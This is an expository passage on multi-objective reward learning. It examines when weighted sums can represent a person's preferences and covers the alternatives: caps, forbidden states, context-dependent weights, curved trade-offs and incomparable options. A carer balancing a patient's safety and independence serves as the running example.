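A weighted sum also adds up each value over time, so ten hours of company count the same whether the patient gets one hour a day for ten days or all ten on the first day. Someone who keeps a secret for 364 days and reveals it on the last day of the year gets a nearly perfect total for confidentiality.

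Finally, when outcomes are uncertain, a weighted sum ranks options only by their expected totals. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing. If these are numbers of people rescued, a rescuer who maximizes a weighted sum has to prefer the gamble, because its average is 5.5. Many decent people would choose the certain five, and an observer who assumes a weighted sum would have to explain that choice some other way, such as by a low weight on saving lives.

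### When preferences can be written as a sum

The main condition economists have identified for a sum to represent someone's preferences is mutual preferential independence. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015) defines this to mean that trade-offs among any of the attributes don't depend on the levels of the others. For example, if the carer also cares about cost, she must be willing to give up the same amount of safety for an outing whether the care is cheap or expensive.

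The economist Gérard Debreu proved the central result in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959). Suppose a person's preferences are continuous, meet this condition and depend on at least three values. Then there is a function vᵢ for each value such that she always prefers the option with the larger

v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₘ(xₘ)

where xᵢ is the option's level on value i. (With only two values, the condition hardly requires more than that she prefers more of each, so a stronger one is necessary.)

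The functions in this sum can be curved, so it need not be a weighted sum of the levels. Suppose the carer ranks options by √safety + √independence. Her preferences meet the condition, but the rate at which she trades safety for independence varies. If safety is at 1 and independence at 9, a little more safety is worth three times as much to her as the same amount of independence. If the levels are reversed, it is worth a third as much. Preferential independence therefore supports the assumption that values do not interact, but not the assumption of a constant rate.

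We can make the weighted sum correct again by scoring safety by its square root. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* credits this argument for linear rewards to Ng and Russell. It works for a single choice, but often not for a sequence of choices. Suppose the worth of company to the patient is the square root of the total hours he receives. Then one nine-hour visit is worth 3 and four one-hour visits are worth 2. If we instead take the square root for each visit and add the results, the long visit is still worth 3 but the four short ones are worth 4, so the order is reversed. To avoid this, the reward for an hour of company would have to depend on how many hours came before it. The state would therefore have to include a count of those hours, just as it would need a count to reward a firefighter's fairness between floors.

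Debreu's sum also represents only the order of the options. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) points out that statements about strength of preference, such as one improvement being twice as large as another, need further assumptions. It notes that some applied papers cite mutual preferential independence without mentioning those assumptions, and that popular textbooks, including Keeney and Raiffa's from 1976, do not discuss the issue. The graded comparisons that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues want from experts are statements about strength of preference.

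Choices between gambles require a stronger condition, additive independence, which Keeney and Raiffa's book helped make standard. The course notes *Multiattribute Utility Theory* explain it with pairs of coin flips. In the first gamble, the patient gets either 10 on both safety and independence or 0 on both. In the second, he gets either 10 on safety and 0 on independence, or the reverse. Both gambles give each value an even chance of 10 or 0 and differ only in how the levels are combined. Additive independence requires the carer to be indifferent between them. But if she dreads total failure, she will prefer the second, and if she thinks safety and independence are worth little without each other, she will prefer the first.

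According to the notes, additive independence is a reasonable assumption when there is little uncertainty, and a useful first approximation in complex problems. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* derives more general formulas from weaker conditions and includes the additive formula as a special case.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument that preferences ought to be a weighted sum comes from John Harsanyi's article *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi asked how the good of a society depends on the good of its members, but the mathematics also applies to a person with several values.

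It relies on expected utility theory, in which anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms ranks them by the average of some utility. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem with three conditions. With values in place of people, they are:

1. The person's overall ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
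2. So does the ranking of gambles by each value taken alone.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another on every value, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better on some value, it is better overall.

It follows that, with suitably chosen scales, the sum of the expected utilities for each value gives the overall ranking. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains that Harsanyi's original version had a weaker third condition, which required only that two gambles be equally good overall if they are equally good in every individual respect. That is enough for a weighted sum, but the weights need not be positive.

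The third condition alone excludes a preference for balance. The two coin flips are equally good for safety and equally good for independence, so the condition requires the carer to be indifferent between them. If she isn't, she rejects a premise of the theorem, so its conclusion gives her no reason to change her mind. Greaves mentions a parallel objection from the original debate, that people who believe equality is valuable in itself have a principled reason to reject conditions like the third. Diamond and Sen questioned the first condition instead, arguing that an overall moral ranking need not satisfy the axioms of expected utility.

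The utilities in the theorem may also differ from the totals that an observer measures. In the debate about society, Sen and Weymark objected that Harsanyi's utilities, which come from people's attitudes to risk, need not measure their well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory, so the dispute is largely about words. An observer trying to recover weights can rely less on this reply, because the value rewards have a fixed meaning, such as lives saved or litres of fuel. The rescuer who prefers five certain rescues to an even chance of eleven can satisfy all three conditions. Her utility is then a curved function of the number of rescues, and the theorem supports a sum of such utilities, not a weighted sum of rescues and whatever else she values.

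Even when Harsanyi's theorem applies, the weights depend on the scale of the utilities they multiply, just as a weight on fuel depends on the units used to measure it. In *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Mononen notes the standard criticism that the weights therefore can't be separated from the utilities, but proves that both can often be identified when people depart from expected utility theory.

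### A carer who chooses the compromise

Suppose the carer can organize the patient's care in three ways. She can keep the doors locked, which scores 10 for safety and 0 for independence. She can let him come and go as he likes, which scores 0 for safety and 10 for independence. Or she can let him out with a companion at fixed times, a clumsy arrangement that scores 4 on both. She always chooses the third option.

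No weights explain this. If safety has weight w and independence 1 - w, locked doors are worth 10w, open doors 10(1 - w), and the compromise 4. One of the first two is always worth at least 5. The compromise is Pareto-optimal, because each alternative is worse on one of the values, but like the riverside road it is never the best option for any weights. (Weights of zero on both values would make all three equally good, which explains nothing.)

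The maximum-entropy model allows for mistakes, so it can be fitted to her choices anyway. The result depends on which weights the observer permits:

| Weights permitted | Best fit | Chance of the compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative, summing to one | (0.5, 0.5) | 15.5% |
| Non-negative, any size | (0, 0) | 33.3% |
| Any | Both negative, falling without limit | Approaches 100% |

Among weights that sum to one, equal weights come closest to predicting her choices. They make each extreme worth 5 and the compromise worth 4, so the model gives the compromise a probability of e⁴/(2e⁵ + e⁴), or 15.5%. It therefore treats the compromise as an occasional mistake, although she chooses it every time.

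At these weights, the model predicts an average of 4.84 for each value, but the average in the carer's record is 4. Fitting the model therefore lowers both weights. At zero, all three arrangements are equally likely, and the predicted average is 4.67, which is still too high. If negative weights are forbidden, both weights end at zero, and the carer appears to care about neither safety nor independence. Pooling the trips of two drivers with opposite priorities produced the same result, but this record comes from one person whose choices never vary.

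If the observer allows negative weights, the fit keeps improving. At (-1, -1), the compromise is worth -8 and each extreme -10, so the model predicts the compromise 79% of the time. At (-2, -2), that rises to 96%. The model now predicts the carer's choices very well, but its weights mean that the carer dislikes both safety and independence. If a machine with weights of (-1, -1) took over and could also neglect the patient completely, scoring 0 on both values, it would do so more than 99.9% of the time.

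An observer who compared predictions with behavior would notice the poor fit in the first two cases. The problem is harder to notice when the weights fit well at first. If the compromise scored 6 on both values, it would be the best option for every w between 0.4 and 0.6, and the carer would seem to give the values roughly equal weight. If the companion then became less reliable and the compromise's scores fell to 4, the recovered weights would predict a switch to one of the extremes. But she would stay with the compromise, because she wanted balance all along. The ratio-seeking judge in the Delivery experiment posed a similar problem.

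### Tossing a coin instead

The standard reply is that the carer has overlooked a better option. She could toss a coin to decide whether to lock the doors or open them. On average this yields (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both values. If she can choose at random and only expected totals matter, the compromise is not Pareto-optimal.

This reply works in general. If policies can be mixed at random, the set of achievable expected totals is always convex, so every Pareto-optimal combination of expected totals is optimal under some linear weights. The difficulty arises for deterministic policies. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a fundamental disadvantage of linear scalarization that it cannot find deterministic policies in concave regions of the Pareto front, where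 the front dips below a straight line between two other policies. It credits the finding to *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues, 2008), which recommends looking instead for a set of policies that approximates the whole front. The point (4, 4) lies in a concave region because the line from (10, 0) to (0, 10) passes through (5, 5). The limitation also appears in practice. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) compares several algorithms and reports that scalarization often struggles to approximate the front accurately.

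The carer can reply that her patient will never experience the average of (5, 5), because after the coin toss he is either locked in or unprotected. She might want balance in every outcome, not just on average. If she judges each outcome by its lower score, the compromise is worth 4 and the coin toss is worth 0 whichever way it lands.

She could alternate, locking the doors on odd days and opening them on even days. Over two days this yields (10, 10) without relying on chance, compared with (8, 8) for the compromise. If scores simply add up over time, she should alternate. But a fall on an even day may do lasting damage that extra safety on odd days cannot undo, in which case scores don't simply add up over time.

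Even where the coin toss is acceptable, equal weights do not explain it, because they give the same value, 5, to the coin toss, to locking the doors every day and to leaving them open every day. A machine given these weights could keep the patient locked in permanently and still be acting optimally.

### What a single reward cannot express

Skalse and Abate study rewards that are scalar (a single number) and Markovian (dependent only on the current state and action). They prove that if any such reward can rank all policies in the same order as a given rule for combining several objectives, then a weighted sum of the individual rewards can too. Matching the full ranking is a demanding standard, but if no weighted sum meets it, a neural network trained to compute the reward from the state and action cannot meet it either.

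They apply this to four rules that a thoughtful person might well use. Here is how each would rank the carer's options:

| Rule | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Put safety strictly first, and use independence only to break ties | Locked, compromise, open |
| Maximize the lower of the two scores | Compromise, then the others tied |
| Meet as many minimum standards as possible (here, 3 on each value) | Compromise, then the others tied |
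| Require at least 3 for safety, then maximize independence | Compromise, locked, open |

No scalar Markovian reward reproduces any of these rules, except in trivial cases, such as when one value's expected total is never higher than the other's and the lower score is therefore always the same one. (Skalse and Abate apply the rules to expected totals, so their version of the second rule would rank the coin toss above the compromise. The carer who wants balance in every outcome uses a different rule.)

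Part of the reason is that a reward of this kind does not depend on what happened earlier. Suppose the carer repeatedly chooses between an action that earns a point of safety and one that earns a point of independence, and she wants to maximize the lower total. She should choose whichever value has the lower total so far, so she has to know what happened earlier. But for a scalar Markovian reward, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

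One limit of the theorem is that its definition requires the reward to rank every policy correctly. Skalse and Abate point out that the result is very different if only the best policy has to be right, because any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some reward. For instance, we could reward the carer for doing whatever she does. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because a learning program rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. An observer has a similar reason to require it, since a reward for whatever the carer does wouldn't show how she would compare two arrangements she hasn't chosen.

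The theorem also assumes a fixed set of states. If the state included the running totals, the reward could depend on them, which would allow a wider range of rules but make the planning problem much larger.

Skalse and Abate reach a similar conclusion about risk. To make an agent cautious, an economist would replace the total reward with a curved function of it, such as its logarithm, so that each additional unit counts for less. They prove that no second reward can have totals equal to this function of the first reward's totals, because if two rewards rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, one's totals must equal the other's multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. (The proof requires a discount factor of at least 0.5, which covers nearly all practical cases.) In some environments a suitable second reward does exist, but constructing it takes detailed knowledge of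 the environment, and it would lead to different behavior elsewhere.

Skalse and Abate also identify a kind of task that depends on what an agent could have done, such as requiring that a robot always be able to return to where it started, whether or not it does. Independence may be a value of this kind. A patient who chooses to stay in and one who is locked in may spend identical days, but only the first is free to leave. In any one house, a reward can capture this difference if someone works out all the states from which the patient could leave. But they prove that no single ordinary reward can capture it in every environment. If the locks change, the old reward for independence may be wrong even though the carer's weights are right.

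In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) ask whether any ethical guidance for reinforcement learning agents can avoid being reduced to a single number. If it can't, they suggest, the limitation may lie in standard reinforcement learning itself and not only in the design of particular algorithms.

### Imitating a strict priority

A weighted sum cannot reproduce the whole ranking given by the rule that puts safety strictly first, but with a large enough weight on safety it can often select the same best policy. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to train a simulated car whose values are safety, achievement (reaching its goal) and comfort. The designer states the order of the values, and an algorithm calculates weights that make the car follow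 it.

An earlier workshop paper, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, gives the proof. With two values, the less important one has a weight of 1. Each policy that falls short on the more important value loses some of it and may gain some of the other, and the proof divides the gain by the loss for each such policy. If the weight on the more important value is larger than the largest of these ratios, no gain on the lesser value can make up for a loss on the greater. For three or more values, the proof repeats this step, treating the weighted sum of the less important values as a single value.

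A carer who puts safety strictly first would keep the doors locked. Opening them would gain 10 points of independence and lose 10 of safety, a ratio of 1. The compromise would gain 4 and lose 6, a ratio of 0.67. Locked doors therefore also have the highest weighted sum whenever safety has more weight than independence.

Now suppose that a door alarm becomes available that scores 9.9 for safety and 5 for independence. The carer still locks the doors, because locking them scores 10 for safety. To explain this choice, the weight on safety has to be over 50. If a better alarm scores 9.99 for safety, the weight has to be over 500. She has no rate of exchange between safety and independence, so the required weight reflects how good the available alternatives are, and it increases even though her values have not changed.

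An example in the workshop paper shows how wide the range of suitable weights can be. An agent chooses once among four actions with rewards of (5, 4, -1), (1, -2, 8), (4, 3, 8) and (5, 3, 2). The third value has the highest priority, then the first, then the second, so the right action is the one that earns (4, 3, 8). Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues show that weights of (10, 1, 100) and (3, 1, 4) both lead to this action. Weights of (1, 1, 1) and (5, 1, 1) also lead to it, even though (5, 1, 1) gives the top-priority value only a fifth of the weight of the value ranked below it. An observer who recovered (5, 1, 1) would fully account for the agent's choice but wrongly conclude that the first value has the highest priority.

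The car's designer avoids this problem because they already know the priority and need only some weights that produce it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest weights that work, because they assume that giving incentives is costly. The problem arises for an observer, who would take the weights as evidence of the priority. The Pac-Man demonstrator had a true penalty for eating ghosts, but the recovered penalty was about four times too large. Someone with a strict rule against eating ghosts would have no true penalty to recover.

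The proof applies to problems with finitely many states and actions. These have finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest nonzero loss of safety and the ratios have a maximum. If options vary continuously, there may be no maximum. Suppose the carer could choose any scores on the curve x² + y² = 100, like the one for people helped and tiles cleaned, where x is safety and y is independence. Near the point (10, 0), she can gain a good deal of independence for almost no loss of safety, so any positive weight on independence, however small, moves the best choice away from that point.

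For the same reason, no weights can reproduce the whole ranking even in a finite problem, once policies can involve chance. Choosing locked doors 40% of the time and open doors 60% of the time yields an average of 4 for safety and 6 for independence. Choosing the compromise 99% of the time and locked doors 1% of the time yields 4.06 and 3.96. A carer who puts safety strictly first must prefer the second mixture, so safety must have more than 34 times the weight of independence. Other pairs of mixtures differ even less in safety and require even larger weights, without limit. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) avoids the problem by learning policies for a strict priority without weights.

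### Why use a weighted sum at all

Despite these exceptions, weighted sums are common, mainly because they keep planning manageable. Most planning methods rely on the Bellman equation, in which the best total from the current state equals the reward for the next step plus the best total from the state that follows. This works with a weighted sum because whatever the agent has already earned adds the same amount to every option, so the agent can ignore it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give this as the reason linear scalarization, or weighted summing, is widely used despite its limitations. A carer who maximizes the lower of two totals cannot ignore the past, so a planner for her would need to keep track of both. If each total could take 50 values, the 400 states of the simulated burning building would become a million.

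A weighted sum can also be learned from little data. With five values, such as the household robot's five objectives, an observer has to learn only four ratios. If each pair of values could also interact, through a term for the product of their scores, the observer would have to learn ten more numbers. The delivery robot came close to its target after 25 comparisons, and it could hardly have learned an arbitrary rule for combining three totals from so few.

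The weights are also easy to read, so the person they describe can object to them. Ghasemi and Crowley warn that compressing several moral considerations into one reward can hide the trade-offs between them. This criticism is fair when a designer writes the reward as a single number, but it applies less to a list of weights, which shows the trade-offs to readers who know the units.

The best defense of a weighted sum may be that it is a good approximation for small changes, since a short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight. For example, suppose the carer who ranks options by √safety + √independence has a patient at 4 for safety and 9 for independence. A small gain in safety is then worth 1.5 times as much to her as an equal gain in independence, so her choices among slightly different arrangements will look like those of someone who gives safety a weight of 0.6 and independence 0.4.

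Suppose she trades 0.03 points of safety for 0.05 of independence. The weighted sum rises by 0.002, and her true score rises too, from 5 to 5.0008. If the trade is a hundred times larger, 3 points of safety for 5 of independence, the weighted sum rises by 0.2, but her true score falls from 5 to 4.74. Advice based on the recovered weights would therefore be right for the small trade but wrong for the large one.

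Whether a weighted sum is good enough therefore depends partly on how much the options differ. A commuter's routes may differ by a few minutes and a little fuel, while locking or unlocking a patient's door changes both safety and independence a great deal. The recovered weights also depend on the patient's current levels of safety and independence. If the same patient were at (9, 4), an observer would recover weights of 0.4 and 0.6 from the same carer, so a report of her weights is incomplete without the levels at which she made her choices.

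## Limits, contexts and curved trade-offs

When no single set of weights describes a person's choices, an observer can look for a limit she never exceeds, weights that differ between situations, or a trade-off between values that changes with the amounts involved. Each of these takes more data to estimate than fixed weights do, and the same record of behavior may fit more than one of them.

### A cap on harm

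Suppose a demonstrator can follow two policies. One earns 10 units of reward and does 4 units of harm, and the other earns 6 and does no harm. She wants as much reward as possible while keeping her average harm at or below a cap.

If the cap is 1, she follows the harmful policy a quarter of the time and earns 7 on average. If the cap is 3, she follows it three-quarters of the time and earns 9 on average. Any cap strictly between 0 and 4 leads her to mix the two policies.

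Suppose an observer assumes a weighted sum in which each unit of harm cancels λ units of reward. The harmful policy is worth 10 - 4λ and the harmless one 6, so they tie at λ = 1. She should always choose the harmful policy if λ is lower and never if it is higher. A mixture is optimal only at λ = 1, where every mixture is equally good, so the observer infers λ = 1 whether her cap is 1 or 3.

An observer who suspects that the demonstrator has a cap on harm can calculate it from her record, because it equals her average harm. Whether she has a cap or a fixed weight on harm matters when her options change. Suppose a third policy earns 10 with only 2 units of harm. With a weight of 1 on harm, this policy is worth 8 and the other two are worth 6 each, so a machine using that weight would always choose it and do 2 units of harm, whereas a demonstrator with a cap of 1 would choose it only half the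 time.

The maximum-entropy model distinguishes the two caps, but it represents them as different weights on harm. It fits a λ of about 1.27 to the demonstrator with the cap of 1 and about 0.73 to the one with the cap of 3. When the third policy is available, the model with λ = 1.27 does about 1.8 units of harm on average, well over the cap of 1.

The demonstrator might apply her cap to every run instead of to the average. Then any cap below 4 rules out the harmful policy completely, and her behavior shows only that the cap is below 4.

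### Forbidden states

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* presents MOCI, a method for inferring the strictest kind of limit, a set of states that nobody may enter. It assumes that all demonstrators obey the same prohibitions and belong to a known number of types, each with its own weights. The observer knows what each action does but not which type produced each trajectory. Choices follow the maximum-entropy model, except that any trajectory through a forbidden state has zero probability.

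The method repeats three steps:

1. Use the current weights and prohibitions to compute the probability that each trajectory came from each type.
2. Adjust each type's weights to fit the trajectories, counting each trajectory in proportion to that probability.
3. For each state that no demonstrator visited, compute how much forbidding it would raise the probability of the recorded trajectories. Forbid the state with the largest gain, and continue until the best remaining gain falls below a threshold.

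The third step works because forbidding a state shifts probability to the trajectories that avoid it. If the model assigns a 10% probability to a trip crossing a square and no recorded trip does, forbidding the square makes every recorded trip 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as probable. Forbidding an unvisited state can never make the record less probable, so without a threshold the method would forbid nearly everything the demonstrators happened to miss.

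The choice of threshold therefore matters. The researchers cite a usual range of 0.01 to 2 for the average gain in log-probability per trajectory. With one type of demonstrator, the lowest threshold forbids an unvisited square if the model predicts that just 1% of trips will cross it, while the highest forbids it only if the model predicts 86%. A square can also go unvisited by chance. If each of twenty trips has a 10% chance of crossing a square, all twenty will miss it about 12% of the time.

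The researchers tested MOCI on small grids with grass, rocks and forbidden water. Ten simulated trajectories came from a demonstrator who preferred grass and ten from one who preferred rocks. MOCI identified the water as forbidden and gave each demonstrator a positive weight on their preferred terrain. It also labeled as forbidden some ordinary squares that neither demonstrator had visited.

On a five-by-five grid, MOCI's mean squared error in identifying forbidden squares was 0.027, or about two-thirds of a square per grid. Two earlier methods, which assume a single type of demonstrator, had errors of 0.25 and 0.36. But separate weights seem to explain little of this improvement. In another test, on 50 simulated datasets, MOCI's error was 0.0267 with one weight vector and 0.0233 with two, a difference much smaller than the variation between datasets.

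The recovered weights on water are also negative for both types. Since nobody enters the water, a prohibition and a strong dislike both explain the record, and MOCI reports both. A person could fairly object that she has no rule against water and just prefers to stay dry.

MOCI cannot infer limits that people sometimes break, such as a speed limit. The researchers hope to apply it to cancer treatment, where patients share clinical limits on toxicity but differ in how they weigh survival against quality of life. A toxicity limit applies to a running total, so each state would have to include the dose so far. Distinguishing 50 dose levels would multiply the number of states by 50, and the computing time by roughly as much. Even then, MOCI would find only limits that hold in every treatment, not a cap on average harm.

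### Weights that depend on the situation

A driver may favor efficiency on highways and sustainability in dense districts, where more people breathe the exhaust. If the observer knows which roads belong to which context, they can split each value reward in two, giving highway time, district time, highway fuel and district fuel, and fit four fixed weights instead of two. The total reward is still a weighted sum, so ordinary planning methods work. These methods can also plan a whole trip across both contexts, whereas the Pac-Man orchestrator switches between policies trained separately.

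The main drawback of estimating separate weights for each context is that it takes more data. In the earlier example of two routes, a hundred trips gave an error of about 0.18 in the efficiency weight. If half the trips take place in each context, the error in each weight is about 0.26. Choices within one context also can't show how the driver compares a minute on the highway with a minute in a district. To learn that, we need to see her choose between routes that trade highway minutes for district minutes.

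A single curved rule can produce the same pattern. Suppose the driver burns about 1 unit of fuel on highway trips and accepts up to 0.5 units of extra time per unit of fuel saved. On district trips she burns about 4 units and accepts up to 2. Her efficiency weight may be 2/3 on highways and 1/3 in districts. Or she may minimize time + fuel²/4 everywhere, so that each additional unit of fuel matters more the more she has already burned. This rule also gives a rate of 0.5 near 1 unit of fuel and 2 near 4 units.

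More of her usual trips would not settle the matter, because place and fuel use vary together. The observer needs trips that separate them:

| Trip | Offer | If her weights depend on place | If she follows the curved rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long highway trip burning 4 units | Save 1 unit of fuel for 1 unit of time | Refuses, since the saving is worth 0.5 | Accepts, since it is worth 1.75 |
| Short district trip burning 1 unit | Save 0.5 units of fuel for 0.5 units of time | Accepts, since the saving is worth 1 | Refuses, since it is worth 0.19 |

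Contexts also make it easy to overfit. With a separate context for every junction, an observer could fit any habit and learn nothing about what the driver will do elsewhere. It is safer to choose the contexts before fitting the weights, and then check the weights on trips left out of the fit.

### Reputation as a changing weight

The agent's own past conduct can also be a context. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose rewards depend on how well it has recently followed norms. Designers write the legal and safety norms as rules, and the system replaces any action that breaks them with the closest permitted one. The agent can break social norms, which a model learns from examples of behavior, but doing so lowers its "reputation".

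Reputation is a number w between 0 and 1. A violation lowers it at once, to zero if the violation is serious. After each step without a violation, it rises by

α(eʷ - 1) + 0.001

until it reaches 1. The designer sets α, which controls how quickly the agent is forgiven. From zero, full recovery takes 4 steps when α is 10 and 45 steps when α is 0.1. The agent receives only the fraction w of any positive task reward, and negative rewards grow to as much as double when w is zero. Since the agent's state includes w, it can take its reputation into account when choosing what to do.

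In a small grid world, the agent earns 100 for reaching a goal, loses 1 per step and should stay off the lawn. Varys and colleagues calculated the discounted totals for three routes:

| α | Steps to recover | Worst offender | Lesser offender | Around the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 1.6 | 8 | -7 | 73 | 67 |
| 1.2 | 9 | -8 | 27 | 67 |

The route around the lawn always scores 67, because an agent that breaks no norms keeps its full reputation. A designer can therefore lower α until this route scores highest.

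Another test used a simulated car that earns more reward for crossing a busy junction quickly. Simulated human drivers took 217 to 225 time steps. The car took about 200 steps with α at 10 or 0.5. With α at 0.1, it took 225 on average, and its behavior was statistically indistinguishable from the drivers'. A car with only the written rules took about 150 steps and accelerated aggressively. A car with only the learned norms took about 160 and drove through the junction without giving way.

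The experiments show that a changing weight can steer an agent, but they do not recover such a weight from behavior. Varys and colleagues tried several values of α until the car drove like the simulated people. An observer would also find α hard to infer, since every α of 1.2 or less in the grid world leads to the same route around the lawn. But the setting is easy to discuss, because someone who thinks 45 steps is too long to hold a mistake against a driver can say so.

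### Learning a curve

To identify a curved trade-off, the observer has to see choices at different levels of each value. For the carer who ranks arrangements by √safety + √independence, a little more safety is worth 1.5 times as much as the same increase in independence when safety is 4 and independence is 9, but only 0.67 times as much when safety is 9 and independence is 4. An observer who knows both rates can rule out fixed weights.

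Finding the curve takes a further assumption about its shape. Suppose the observer assumes that she maximizes

a × safetyᵖ + b × independenceᵖ

with a and b positive. The two rates then imply that p is 0.5 and that a and b are equal, which is her actual rule. But two rates will determine p and the ratio of a to b whether or not the formula is right. A third rate, measured at another pair of levels, would test it. At (1, 9), for example, the formula predicts a rate of 3.

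More flexible curves need more such measurements, and any curve makes planning over many steps harder.

Some methods that go beyond a single weight vector still assume straight trade-offs. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, estimate a range of weight vectors, which they call a cone. They fit weights to noisy comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, repeat the fit on resampled data, and take the cone that the estimates span. They then draw weight vectors from the cone, compute the best policy for each, and discard any policy that another beats on every objective.

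According to their analysis, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to d/ε², where d is the number of objectives and ε is the permitted error. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of objectives takes twice as many.

One test of the method used a simulated thermostat that balances energy efficiency against comfort. The simulated user's weights were 0.3 and 0.7, and the average recovered weights were 0.232 and 0.768. Ordinary logistic regression, which gives a single weight vector, was almost as accurate, with a total error in its weights of 0.139 compared with 0.136 for the new method. The new method's cone also provides a choice of policies.

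Cherukuri and Lala also plot the recovered comfort weights against the energy weights and get a curve, which probably comes from the way the algorithm scales the weights. The algorithm draws vectors of length one, so the squares of the two weights add up to one and the points lie on a circle. An energy weight of 0.35, for instance, requires a comfort weight of 0.94. Cherukuri and Lala interpret the curve as evidence that users accept moderate energy savings but resist giving up comfort beyond a certain point. This can't be right for their simulated user, whose weights never change. They acknowledge elsewhere that their framework assumes linear preferences and may miss strict priorities or trade-offs that depend on context.

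The cone's width shows how uncertain the observer is about a person's weights. Another possible mistake is to read it as how unsure the person is of her own priorities. Someone with firm priorities would still have a wide cone if she had answered only a few questions. The simulated user has only one weight vector, so more comparisons should make the cone narrower.

### When a person cannot rank two options

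The carer herself may have no settled rate for trading safety against independence. An observer who makes her choose between locked and open doors anyway will fit the weights as if her answer reflected such a rate. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* instead allows four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they can't be compared.

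The paper cites some experimental evidence that people need the fourth answer. Tversky and Shafir found that people put off decisions more often when the options conflict, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that people make more consistent choices when they are allowed to defer.

The model gives each answer a score, and the probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. For two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first option's lead on each. The scores are:

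- First is better: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- Second is better: -(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- Equally good: α
- Can't be compared: β + γ|δ₁ - δ₂|/√2

The numbers α and β set how readily the person gives the last two answers, and γ sets how much conflict between the objectives matters to her. (This α has nothing to do with forgiveness in HAVA.) The sum δ₁ + δ₂ needs no weights, because the scales of the two objectives already include them. With the paper's experimental settings of α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the model predicts these answers:

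| Lead on safety, independence | First better | Second better | Equally good | Can't be compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 84.2% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| (0, 0) | 17.5% | 17.5% | 47.5% | 17.5% |
| (1, -1) | 14.8% | 14.8% | 40.3% | 30.1% |
| (10, -10) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.6% |

The last row compares locked doors with open ones. The standard Bradley-Terry model with equal weights predicts a 50–50 split for each of the last three rows, so it makes the same prediction for a serious dilemma as for a choice between identical options.

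The method tries to learn the objectives themselves from these answers, but the researchers prove that even unlimited answers leave some ambiguity. The answers determine the sum of the objectives, but not whether the objectives conflict sharply or the person is highly sensitive to conflict. If locked doors really score (10, 0) and open doors (0, 10), a model that scores them (7.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 7.5) predicts the same answers, provided it also doubles γ. With two objectives, the only other ambiguity is which objective is which, but with three or more, infinitely many different sets of objectives predict the same answers.

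The researchers illustrated this on a five-by-five grid, using 5,000 comparisons from a simulated expert and giving the method the true γ. With two objectives, reaching a target square and staying near the top row, the method recovered the reward for the target almost exactly and the general pattern of the reward for the top row. When they added a third objective, avoiding squares beside obstacles, the method assigned part of its penalty to the other two.

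The fourth answer also makes fitting harder. The researchers prove that any model meeting their basic requirements can have several places where a fitting procedure gets stuck. Their error bound for such a fit includes a term that grows with the share of "can't be compared" answers and does not shrink with more data. For two objectives, they give a slower procedure that avoids the problem.

The model does not learn a curved rule either, because its objectives are still sums over the steps of a trajectory. It contributes a way to leave two options unranked. A machine with the carer's answers could reject any arrangement that is worse than another on both values and let her choose among the rest.

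### Choosing between them

To describe someone with five values using fixed weights, an observer needs four ratios. The table shows what each alternative to fixed weights adds, assuming the value rewards are known.

| Addition | Numbers to learn | What the observer needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on each value | Up to 5 more | Choices where more reward would mean exceeding a cap |
| Weights for three known contexts | 14 ratios in place of 4 | Trade-offs within each context and between contexts |
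| A curve with one exponent per value | 5 more | Trade-offs at several levels of each value |
| A "can't be compared" answer | 3 more | Direct questions, including some about sharp conflicts |

The number of additional parameters is only a rough guide to how much data is needed. A single cap may be impossible to find if the person never comes near it, while a few well-chosen trips can distinguish two contexts.

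Caps are the easiest to identify. A carer can say whether she has a rule against more than one fall a month, and the observer can test her answer by offering larger benefits in exchange for more falls. She will refuse every offer if she has a cap, but may eventually accept one if she has a steep, continuous trade-off curve instead. A mistaken cap can do more damage than a slightly mistaken weight, because a machine that applies the cap will reject every option beyond it, however good.

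Weights that vary by context remain readable as long as there are few contexts. A driver, for example, can look at a short table of weights and object that she cares about fuel on highways too. For many people, varying the weights by context is probably the best first extension of a fixed-weight model, since it uses the same fitting and planning methods.

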